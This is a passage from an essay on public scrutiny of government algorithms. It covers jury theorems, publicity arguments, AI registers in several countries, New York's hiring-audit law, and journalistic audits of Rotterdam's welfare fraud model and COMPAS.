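| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 74.0% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | 80% | about 2% |

The majority's accuracy never exceeds 80% when the judges share evidence, however many join. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding more makes the group worse, so a single judge would be best.

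Both problems are common in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that even people who vote in secret and never speak to one another may have heard the same witness or absorbed the same ideas. It also describes a tension between the two assumptions. Independence can be restored by considering only cases in which the judges share the same evidence and other common influences, but some of those cases are misleading, and in them the judges are wrong more often than right. Estlund wants to defend democracy partly by the quality of its decisions, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he sees "fatal" obstacles to using the theorem to do so.

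The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether the fraud model wrongly flags single parents more often than other claimants, but there may not be one to whether w should be 3 or 8. The theorem therefore can't replace the legitimacy argument.

### Public ignorance of technical matters

The mathematics can even support rule by experts. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Condorcet jury theorem*, if judges differ in skill, the best rule gives each vote a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. It would take about 40 independent people at 60% to match the expert's accuracy by majority vote. Most members of the public have never had to interpret an error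 rate, and many might do worse than chance on a technical question about a fraud model.

Defenders of public involvement usually answer by dividing the work between the public and experts. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, residents decide the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits. Dewey similarly left the investigation to experts and asked the public only to judge how the results bore on common concerns. This works if the experts explain the choices honestly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants citizens to hear from competing experts because a single set of advisers could capture the process.

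Experts can share errors too. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and that many of these advisers work for or have ties to the main suppliers. A committee of eleven such advisers may closely resemble the judges in the middle column of the table.

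Public scrutiny can also uncover a fault that most people miss. If one claimant shows that two identical claims received different scores, others can check the finding, even if a million people noticed nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 outsiders look at the fraud model and each has only a 2% chance of noticing a real fault. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Somebody competent must then sort the real faults from the false alarms. The outsiders also need to look at different things, because if all 200 depend on the same uninformative web page, they will probably all miss the fault.

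The public's variety therefore matters more for detection than its ignorance. The jury theorem both overstates and understates the value of public scrutiny because it treats scrutiny as a vote.

### Bentham, Mill and the incentive to look

An agency that finds a fault in its own fraud model may have to repay people, explain itself to parliament and give up savings it has promised. If it never looks, it avoids all this unless somebody else finds the fault.

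The philosopher Jeremy Bentham regarded openness as a remedy for this sort of temptation. In *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and thought it had no place in the ordinary system of a regular government. He imagined the people who watch officials as a court, the Public Opinion Tribunal, and Tyler explains in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that he thought this court needed open information to do its work. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) interprets him as recommending that citizens steadily distrust authorities in general but trust particular officials and institutions that had proved worthy of it. John Stuart Mill added that merely having to account for one's conduct is a strong reason to behave in a way one can decently account for.

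An agency's financial incentive to repair a fault depends on the chance that outsiders will discover it, which secrecy keeps close to zero. Suppose the agency suspects a fault that would cost 1 million euros to repair, and that compensation and legal fees would add another 3 million if outsiders found it first. An agency that cared only about money would do better to repair the fault at once if the chance of outside discovery were above one in four, because waiting would then cost more than 4 million × 0.25 = 1 million euros on average.

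Publicity can also discourage testing, because a nervous manager may choose not to commission internal tests if outsiders can demand the agency's reports on them. The incentive therefore works better when outsiders can also find faults without the agency's help, for example by comparing claimants' letters.

A deeper worry is moral panic, because public attention does not follow the size of a harm. Newspapers can spend a week on a swindler whom the model missed, while 250 honest families whose rent is late may get no coverage. A minister in that position will be tempted to lower the threshold, and publicity will then deter the more embarrassing error rather than the worse one. This is a weakness of the incentive argument, and Bentham's and Mill's confidence in public opinion doesn't remove it.

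But secrecy is a poor defence against panic. The swindler's story will probably get out, and people can't put it in proportion without the figures for wrongful flags. A court or an ombudsman can also hear a complaint in public, at a slower pace than a newspaper campaign and with the agency's reply alongside it.

A system can also be open to public scrutiny without exposing the people in it. Bentham himself made this distinction. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* describes his plan for the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live hidden from a society that would have punished them. Claimants suspected of fraud have a similar interest in keeping their names out of the newspapers.

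Another reason agencies have for secrecy is that fraudsters who know the rules can evade them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* discusses a parallel case in connection with Immanuel Kant, who held that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody at home, yet the raid is not unjust. The police can publicly defend the general policy of surprise raids while keeping the date secret.

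The welfare agency could similarly publish its counts of correct flags, wrongful flags and missed frauds without telling a fraudster how to score below the threshold. It could estimate the missed frauds from a sample of unflagged claims.

Kant's test is hypothetical, so officials could apply it in private and be satisfied with their own answer. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom the entry cites, thinks the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make them more likely to face it. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, held almost the opposite of Kant's view. He thought secrecy could make some actions right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. An official who agreed with Sidgwick might let the public keep believing that careful caseworkers catch every mistake, because the belief keeps people calm and willing to claim.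 But then nobody outside could find out whether the official had miscalculated.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. So his argument does not depend on openness producing better decisions.

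Even if the fraud model is excellent, w is exactly what the claimants would have chosen, and every caseworker is patient, the claimants still depend on the agency's goodwill if it can change all of this next month without telling anyone. They would be freer if they could challenge the agency's decisions and it had to respond. Because the claimants are a minority, elections do not give them this power. As Cohen and Suzor explain, Pettit also looks to institutions such as courts and ombudsmen, through which citizens can contest a decision that fails to serve the public interest.

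This differs from asking for everyone's consent in advance, which would make government impossible. It also differs from an ordinary appeal, which can restore one claimant's payment without changing the threshold. Claimants generally have to act together to challenge the threshold.

Cohen and Suzor, who write mainly about companies, name three conditions for this kind of challenge. People must be able to organise. Power must be divided, so that the body being challenged does not judge the challenge. And people need information from other sources as well as from that body. These conditions also explain their doubts about consultations that companies run themselves. A company that chooses the participants, sets the agenda and then decides which suggestions are feasible can collect many opinions without giving anyone the power to contest its decision.

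Well-resourced groups can come to dominate the right to contest, because organising takes money and time, which a trade association has and a group of benefit claimants usually lacks. *The urban right to AI* accepts that organised interests can capture public participation, and that local discussion can exclude the same people who are already excluded in that place. The literature mostly proposes practical remedies, such as paying people for their time and giving their groups lasting support. These will narrow the gap in resources but not close it. Still, the claimants have more to gain from a right to contest, because the trade association could already lobby the minister without one.

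### If an expert regulator did the work in confidence

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the government left everything to a good regulator. Its staff could read the technical documents, test the model on real files and return a year later to check the repairs. They would not help fraudsters or seek publicity, and they would be right far more often than a random citizen. Those who share Lippmann's view have a strong case, and any workable form of public scrutiny will rely on expert staff like these for much of the testing.

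A regulator could be competent, independent of the agency, and able to inspect and fine it, yet keep all its findings secret. The incentive argument would then apply much less to the agency, which would have a fine to fear, but it would apply to the regulator. Inspectors who approved the model last year do not want to discover that they were mistaken, and they may depend for advice on the supplier-linked experts whom *Lost in Translation* describes. A second secret inspectorate to watch the first would have the same problem. By itself, then, the incentive argument mostly justifies independence from the agency. It also justifies making public the work of whichever overseer has no one else checking it.

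The knowledge argument requires somewhat more openness. A regulator working in private could interview claimants, or survey them as Dong and colleagues did, but claimants who have never heard of a fraud model can't connect it to their late rent and have no reason to compare letters with their neighbours. The people affected therefore have to be told that the model exists and roughly what it does, and when there are thousands of them, that is hard to do without informing everybody.

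Only the arguments from legitimacy and from arbitrary power require publicity for its own sake. A parliament could partly satisfy the legitimacy argument by debating w openly, writing it into law and leaving the regulator to enforce it without publicity. But laws are seldom that specific. They tend to use words such as "proportionate", which leave the choice of threshold to whoever interprets them. Secret enforcement is even harder to reconcile with the argument from arbitrary power, because claimants who rely on a secretive regulator, however wise, have moved from depending on one powerful party's goodwill to depending on another's.

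Expert oversight can be public. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen's idea of a separate "control" branch of government, and proposes such an authority, independent of the executive, to supervise the state's use of AI. Even what he calls "weak" democratic control requires the state to use AI openly and under laws that voters can influence through fair elections. An authority that published its findings and answered complaints in public would keep nearly all the advantages of a regulator that works in private, though it would lose some speed, and the companies it inspects would be somewhat less candid.

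It would also have to choose what to examine. Governments run thousands of algorithms, most of them trivial, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons grants that democratic decisions are expensive. *The urban right to AI* proposes matching the effort to the risk, as cities already do when they consult residents about physical infrastructure. The public should debate the threshold of a model that can delay a family's rent money, but need not debate the agency's spam filter.

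## Registers and other public records of AI use

Claimants can't object to the threshold in a fraud model if they have never heard of the model. Many governments therefore keep an algorithm register, a public list describing the AI or algorithmic systems they use. Some laws require narrower records, such as the results of bias tests.

Any public record of AI use needs rules on who must publish, what each entry must contain, when it must appear, and what happens to an organisation that publishes nothing. Governments have worked mostly on the template for entries. Penalties for leaving a system out tend to be small or nonexistent, and outsiders often can't tell how many systems are missing.

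### Britain's recording standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that British public bodies fill in for each tool. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the procedure. A department lists all its algorithmic tools and identifies those that either significantly influence decisions with a public effect or deal directly with the public. It then publishes a record for each of these on the government's website, unless an exemption applies. The welfare agency's fraud model would meet the first test, because a flag can delay a payment.

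The government first issued the standard in November 2021, and few departments used it while it was voluntary. The website held 59 records in May 2025, and officials had added all but six of them in the previous twelve months. The records cover tools ranging from the supercomputer used to forecast the weather to RentSense, which Camden Council in London uses to find tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

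The increase followed a change of policy. According to *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) had to comply from February 2024. The phased rollout began in March 2024.

Members of Parliament have since tried to find out how complete the records are. One asked whether the technology department kept a register of AI systems across government, and on 13 February Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied by pointing to the recording standard. Another asked how many AI tools were in live use. Murray answered on 24 February that no single mandatory reporting mechanism counts them all, and gave no figure. Without a count of the tools in scope, nobody can say whether 59 records covered most of them or a small fraction.

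The standard is also government policy rather than law. Murray explained that the government enforces it partly through the budget. A team that wants money for a tool in scope must first commit to publishing a record. But the team may still fail to publish one, and the control has less force over tools that a department bought years ago or that its own staff can build without more money.

A record can be clear and still matter little to most people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record for *Parlex* starts with the tool's name, a short description and a list of uses. Civil servants use Parlex to search parliamentary debates and find what members have said about a subject. A reader can understand that in a minute, but the tool has no obvious bearing on anyone's benefits. As of May 2025, the Government Digital Service had not yet assessed whether the published records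 achieved their original purpose.

### Dutch and American counts

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 and left publication voluntary. The Netherlands Court of Audit then asked departments and agencies directly what AI they used, which the British government has not done. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations and found only 5% of the systems in the register.

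In the United States, a 2020 executive order required most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and Congress made this requirement law in 2022. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Agencies must give more detail about uses that affect people's rights or safety, which helps readers find the few important entries among many routine ones. The public inventory excludes the military and intelligence services.

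Neither country's record proves that a legal duty produces complete entries, since agencies still decide what counts as AI. The Dutch audit does show that little can be learned about a register's gaps from the register itself, so finding them required counting the systems another way.

### One entry in Canada's register

Canada published its first register of AI systems across the whole federal government in November 2025. Each entry gives the system's name, developer or vendor, main users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources and intended results, as well as the organisation that uses it and any collections of personal information it draws on. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*, and their account of one entry illustrates what a citizen can learn from the register.

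The Canada Border Services Agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. "Fuzzy" searches look for near matches as well as exact ones, so they can connect two spellings of the same name. According to its register entry, the tool works across several datasets and scores and ranks the results. It uses 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

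A traveller whom officers stop at every crossing could learn from this that the agency uses such software, that it may have compared her name with others, and where some of the data came from. She could cite the collections when requesting her own records under Canada's Privacy Act. A journalist or a member of parliament could use the tool's name to ask a precise question.

But she could not learn how close a match has to be, how many travellers the tool flags, or how often it confuses one person with another. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list is for an error rate or a way to complain. The entry also contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. They might treat it as a hint, or they might have to search everyone flagged. In the second case, the flag in effect determines who is searched, even though a human officer carries out the search.

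Under this template, an entry for the welfare agency's fraud model would name the provider, list past claims as a data source and give faster fraud detection as the expected benefit. A single parent who read it would learn something about the model but still be unable to tell whether it flags people like her too often.

### What 409 entries leave out

Das and colleagues studied the register's entries and did not test the systems they describe. They counted the entries by organisation, user, stage and vendor, then coded the descriptions using a framework for studying algorithms in public administration. The framework separates the algorithm's decision-making, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. One researcher did the first coding, and the other three helped settle doubtful cases. They looked for what the entries repeated and what was missing.

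About 86% of the systems are listed as being for government employees. Much of the Canadian government's AI does draft emails and search documents, but the share of "internal" systems is a poor guide to how many can harm the public, because the field records who operates a system, not whom it affects. Border officers use SSAName3, for example, but travellers bear the consequences. The welfare agency's fraud model would also count as internal, since claimants never use it.

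Roughly a fifth of the systems use personal information, and about a quarter of the entries don't specify their data. Some list only "internal documents" as the source. Microsoft is the most common outside vendor, with 46 systems.

The entries also treat uncertainty unevenly. Some describe the system as a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may fail. Others emphasise accuracy and reliability for tasks in which mistakes are normal, such as checking scanned identity documents. Many mention no risk or limitation. Officials have the final say in many of the decisions that these systems support, but the entries seldom explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise a wrong output, so readers cannot judge the case review that is supposed to make it safe.

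Whole systems may also be missing from the register. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues found no entry under that name and can't tell whether the department left the tool out or described it differently. Either way, people who have read about Chinook can't look it up by name. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations have any entries, though some of the rest may have nothing to report.

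The government already had a stricter rule, a 2019 directive that requires agencies to assess the effects of automated decision systems and publish the results. But completed assessments rarely appear in the register, and an earlier count cited by Das and colleagues found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. If each entry linked to its assessment or noted that none exists, readers could see which systems lack one.

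They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system but cannot challenge it. They also argue that the register shapes what officials and the public regard as AI, and therefore what they think to hold to account. The register presents AI mostly as reliable office equipment and rarely as a way of making decisions that people might dispute.

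The verdict is fair based on the entries, but the study does not measure whether anyone has used the register to challenge a system. It appeared within months of the register, which left little time for that. The lack of detail is also defensible if the register works as an index, with entries that direct readers to an assessment, a test result or an official who has to answer questions. The Canadian government promoted the register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work, and a name and a vendor are nearly enough for that purpose.

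### The EU database and Article 49(2)

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider must enter a high-risk system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The provider outlines the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works. Public authorities that use such a system must also register, and their entries include a summary of the impact assessment where the law requires one. So a high-risk fraud model that a software company supplies to a public agency would appear twice, once for the company and once for the agency.

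Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only authorities can see, so a traveller probably couldn't look up a European counterpart of SSAName3. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The recent dispute was about systems that providers say are not high-risk. The Act lists sensitive fields, such as welfare and hiring, but lets a provider conclude that a system in one of them poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Article 49(2) required the provider to register such a system anyway and briefly give its grounds.

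The fraud model could hardly be exempted in this way, because the 2024 text treats systems that profile individuals as high-risk without exception. But the same company might also sell the agency a program that sorts incoming forms and sets aside incomplete ones, and decide that this is only preparatory work. If the program wrongly sets aside forms from people without a fixed address, their payments will be late even though no fraud score was involved. An entry under Article 49(2) might be the only public sign that the program exists and that the company has judged it not to be high-risk.

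In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete this duty as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights organisations, reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked EU lawmakers in February 2026 to keep it. They argued that deletion would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation, because companies that decided the rules did not apply to them would no longer have to tell anyone. Regulators would also find it harder to identify systems worth checking.

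Deleting the registration requirement would save a company only about €100, according to a Commission estimate quoted by EDRi. It could also prevent thousands of companies from filling the database with harmless programs that nobody needs to look up, as has partly happened with the Canadian register. But a search filter could deal with that clutter, and it can't help people find a program that was never registered.

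The letter addressed the proposal, so it does not show whether the final regulation kept the duty in Article 49(2). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates that regulation to 8 July 2026. If the duty remains, journalists and regulators can read through the exemptions that companies have claimed and pick out the doubtful ones. If it was removed, they will mostly learn of a wrongly exempted system from the people it has harmed.

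### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City went further than listing systems by requiring employers to publish test results. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

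The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a claim under other laws.

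In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The 95% of employers that posted nothing did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else can decide that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that uses no covered tool, because neither posts anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

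The high ratios are hard to interpret for the same reason. The tools may be mostly fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong incentive to claim that its recruiters made the decisions. Green argued that the promise of case review shifts blame, and here it can also take a system out of public view altogether.

The penalties are modest, starting at up to $500 for a first violation, and the city relied largely on complaints to find violations. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool that the employer has not disclosed. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

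Such checks would have been much easier if employers had been required to record every tool, including those they considered exempt. Article 49(2) applies the same idea, and New York's experience is probably the best argument for it.

### Pamuk's case for justifying the whole system

Better enforcement would produce more entries and more audits. The Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that this would be enough, because most proposals require the wrong kind of information. In *Beyond Transparency*, she considers two popular ways of explaining an algorithm and asks who gains power from each.

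A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. For example, a welfare agency might tell a claimant that the model would not have flagged her if the address on her form had matched the one on her tenancy agreement. Such explanations are easy to understand, and software can produce them without revealing how the model works. Many writers think they increase people's autonomy because claimants can act on them.

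Pamuk agrees that explaining what would have changed a decision helps people to reach their goals, but sees a drawback. The claimant has to take the advice on trust, because she can't learn from it whether the rule is sensible or how it treats others. Many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, and whoever chooses which one to mention can steer her behaviour. The problem is worst when the stakes are highest. If parents learned from a child protection algorithm that they could keep their child by moving house or entering treatment, they would hardly be free to ignore the advice, even if they couldn't see the connection.

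Officials gave people this kind of advice long before there were algorithms. Pamuk replies that people can argue with an official, that an algorithm's advice is less likely to make sense, and that following it makes the model's predictions more accurate and the model therefore harder to reform. The last point is least convincing in the welfare example, where the advice is to correct an address and most claimants would want to know about the error. It is much stronger when the advice is to change one's life.

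The other approach is technical transparency, in which the agency publishes the model's inputs and structure, and experts estimate how much each input contributed to the scores. Since the real model may be too complicated to follow, the experts often explain a simpler model built to imitate it. Technical transparency can expose errors, but Pamuk argues that it gives the public both too much information and too little. A claimant who learns that "number of address changes" raised her score still doesn't know whether it is fair to count them.

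A member of the public needs an expert to interpret the material in these records, and the experts often work for the companies that build AI systems. The experts must also make moral choices, such as which kind of unfairness to measure. According to this argument, they become a new group of powerful people who answer to nobody in particular.

Allegheny County was unusually open about the screening tool at its child welfare hotline. It published information about the method, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool treated Black and white families equally and whether it penalised poverty. In Pamuk's view, the county never defended its choices in a public forum that the affected families could reach, so the argument stayed among academics.

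The openness was still useful, because there would have been no argument without it, and experts can also work for claimants' groups. Pamuk accepts that transparency is useful and objects only to treating it as sufficient.

According to Pamuk, the public needs a system-level justification, in which the officials who buy and run a system defend it as a whole, in terms that ordinary people can follow and by appeal to values they can dispute. These officials explain why they introduced the system, what they set it to optimise, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. Legal compliance is not enough, because a new scoring model redistributes burdens much as a new benefit rule does, and people expect politicians to defend new rules even when they are lawful.

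Britain's school examinations in 2020 are Pamuk's best example. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so an algorithm using fixed rules rather than machine learning calculated grades from teachers' rankings and each school's past results. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to earlier years, so people could connect its choice to the consequences. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

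A wrong entry about one pupil's ranking would not have caused that. But the example makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is. The justification came after the harm, and the pupils hardly needed it to know that something had gone wrong, since they got their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Benefit claimants receive separate letters at different times, so they depend far more on figures that somebody else has to compile.

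### The welfare agency's justification

Under the higher threshold, the model flags 350 of the agency's 9,700 honest claims a month. Suppose that single parents make 2,000 of the honest claims, and that the model flags these at twice the rate of the rest. If r is the rate for the others, then:

2,000 × 2r + 7,700 × r = 350

r is therefore about 3%, and the rate for single parents is about 6%. Each month the model wrongly flags around 120 single parents and 230 other people. The three kinds of information would tell a claimant very different things about this.

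| Kind of information | What the agency might publish or send | What she could do with it | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A matching address would have prevented the flag | Correct her form | How the model treats anyone else |
| Technical transparency | Address changes and irregular income raise the score most | Ask an expert to look into it | Why the agency accepts the errors that result |
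| System-level justification | The model wrongly flags 6% of honest single parents and 3% of others, and the agency's reasons for accepting this | Join other claimants in challenging the agency or the minister | Why it flagged her own claim |

The agency would first have to say why it scores claimants for fraud at all. It would then have to defend its choice of 500 flags over 800. Some voters would think the agency too soft and claimants might think it too harsh, but all of them could understand the disagreement. Finally, it would have to explain why single parents should run twice the risk of a late payment. Replying that "the model found it predictive" would not be enough, because that explains how the difference arose but does not justify it.

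A register entry could hold all this in a few extra lines. The claimant would still want the letter about her address, since the justification does not release her rent money. Pamuk is also clear that such a justification works only where critics pay attention and have some way to force officials to respond. An entry that nobody reads would meet neither condition.

Officials would also be writing about their own work. An agency that fears embarrassment may describe its aims in words like "accuracy" and "equity", which is roughly what Pamuk thinks happened in Allegheny County. It may also publish a flattering number. The 350 wrongful flags are the agency's own estimate, and a claimant cannot tell from the entry whether the true figure is 600. Someone outside the agency has to obtain the results and check.

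## How outsiders find faults in deployed systems

Someone who doubts the welfare agency's estimate of 350 wrongful flags a month can inspect the model before anybody complains, or wait for complaints and follow them up. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first approach "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. The paper explains how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, but anyone looking for faults in an AI system can use either approach.

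### Police patrols and fire alarms

In patrol-style oversight, overseers look for problems themselves. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* lists their methods as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings, all of which cost money. In fire-alarm oversight, citizens and interest groups do the watching. The legislature still has to act first by giving them the means to do it, such as access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

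McCubbins later argued in *Abdication or Delegation?* that politicians tend to prefer alarms because they spend less time searching and hear about problems that voters care about, so they get credit for fixing them. He adds that members of Congress lose nothing politically if some groups stay silent, because those groups are unlikely to become an electoral force. In the oversight of AI, that silence is a serious defect if the silent group is the one that the model treats worst.

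Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the people who raise alarms "sentinels" and examine their motives. Students complain when a grade is lower than they expected, never when it is higher. Similarly, claimants will report a late payment, but a fraudster whom the model missed will not report the mistake, so an agency that relies on complaints hears about only one kind of error. Sentinels with extreme views may also raise the alarm so often that overseers stop listening. And if the public cannot easily verify an alarm, the accused can dismiss it as fake, so outsiders who accuse an agency need evidence that others can check.

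A patrol can find the missed fraud by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. But inspectors miss faults they don't measure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition products regularly for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. Organisations also prepare for inspectors. A study of 205 English hospitals, cited in the same paper, found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods.

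Who pays the auditor also matters. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool rather than from the firms they audited. Companies selling AI hiring tools have mostly chosen their own auditors, and one such company, HireVue, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the audit.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes regular checks of the AI that American federal agencies use. Each agency would have its own audit unit. Congress's Government Accountability Office and the agencies' inspectors general would check from outside, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact, much as the White House already reviews major regulations. This is still only a proposal, and most of the known faults in government algorithms have been found in less systematic ways.

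### Rotterdam's fraud model from the inside

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model much like the hypothetical agency's. The consultancy Accenture helped to build it. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, based on 315 pieces of information that included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. It consisted of 500 small decision trees, each of which applied up to nine questions to a person and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to produce documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

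Reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, wanted the model, the code that built it and the data behind it. They filed more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this level of access, and getting it took almost two years.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they obtained a city's model and data. The city answered their first request with the source code, a list of the variables and their importance, evaluations of the model's performance, and its handbook for data scientists. After months of sometimes contentious negotiation, it also released the trained model, which let the reporters calculate a score for anyone they could describe. It withheld the training data, citing privacy, and instead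 sent a web page with charts of each variable. In the page's code, the reporters found real rows of data, without names or postcodes, that the city had disclosed by accident. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, they decided to keep the data until publication.

They then ran two tests on each variable. In the simpler one, they scored the people in the training data and compared how many in each group landed in the top tenth. This can show that the model flags parents more often, but not whether it does so because they are parents. In the other test, they made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. To test gender, for example, they made everybody a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from gender.

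The two tests could give quite different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the reporters changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09, so most of the gap came from characteristics that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. Changing only gender made women 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group, but in the original data, other characteristics that raised men's scores partly hid this effect.

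Language had a larger effect. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set it to good. Combining characteristics widened the gaps. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

Inside access also exposed faults in how the city had built the model. Age influenced the scores more than anything else, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Many recipients had the code "0" in the language field, and the model rated them as riskier than average. The city admitted it did not know what the code meant. A caseworker reviewing a single file could hardly have discovered either problem.

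According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some irregularity, often perhaps an unreported change in someone's circumstances, in about 21% of cases. That would put the model's success rate at roughly 32%, so about two in three of the people it selected had done nothing wrong. An AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters called them "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, because the model did beat chance, but it is hard to see how so small an improvement justified searching people's homes.

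Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to the WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website. The journalists' investigation, published in March 2023, added the size of the disparities for each group, in a form that others could check. It also revealed that the city's code included a script for detecting over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had not used. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions and that it had changed the variables four times before giving up.

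Braun and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. Around half of the people in the training data had committed some irregularity, far more than among recipients in general, so the proportions in the high-risk group might have differed in practice. Some of their invented people were improbable, such as a person over 60 with a small child. Most importantly, the city would not say which people in the data had committed fraud, so the reporters could show that the model flagged women more often, but not that it flagged innocent women more often.

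### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, the risk score that the court allowed in *Loomis*, by comparing defendants' scores with whether they later reoffended. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled white defendants low-risk almost twice as often as Black defendants.

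Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score meant much the same for both races. Similar shares of Black and white defendants labeled high-risk later reoffended.

The two sides measured different things. ProPublica's main measure was the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk. Northpointe relied on predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Both could be right, as a small invented example shows.

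| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Get a high-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| Get the label and reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Get the label and do not reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Predictive value | 35 of 50 = 70% | 14 of 20 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 15 of 50 = 30% | 6 of 80 = 7.5% |

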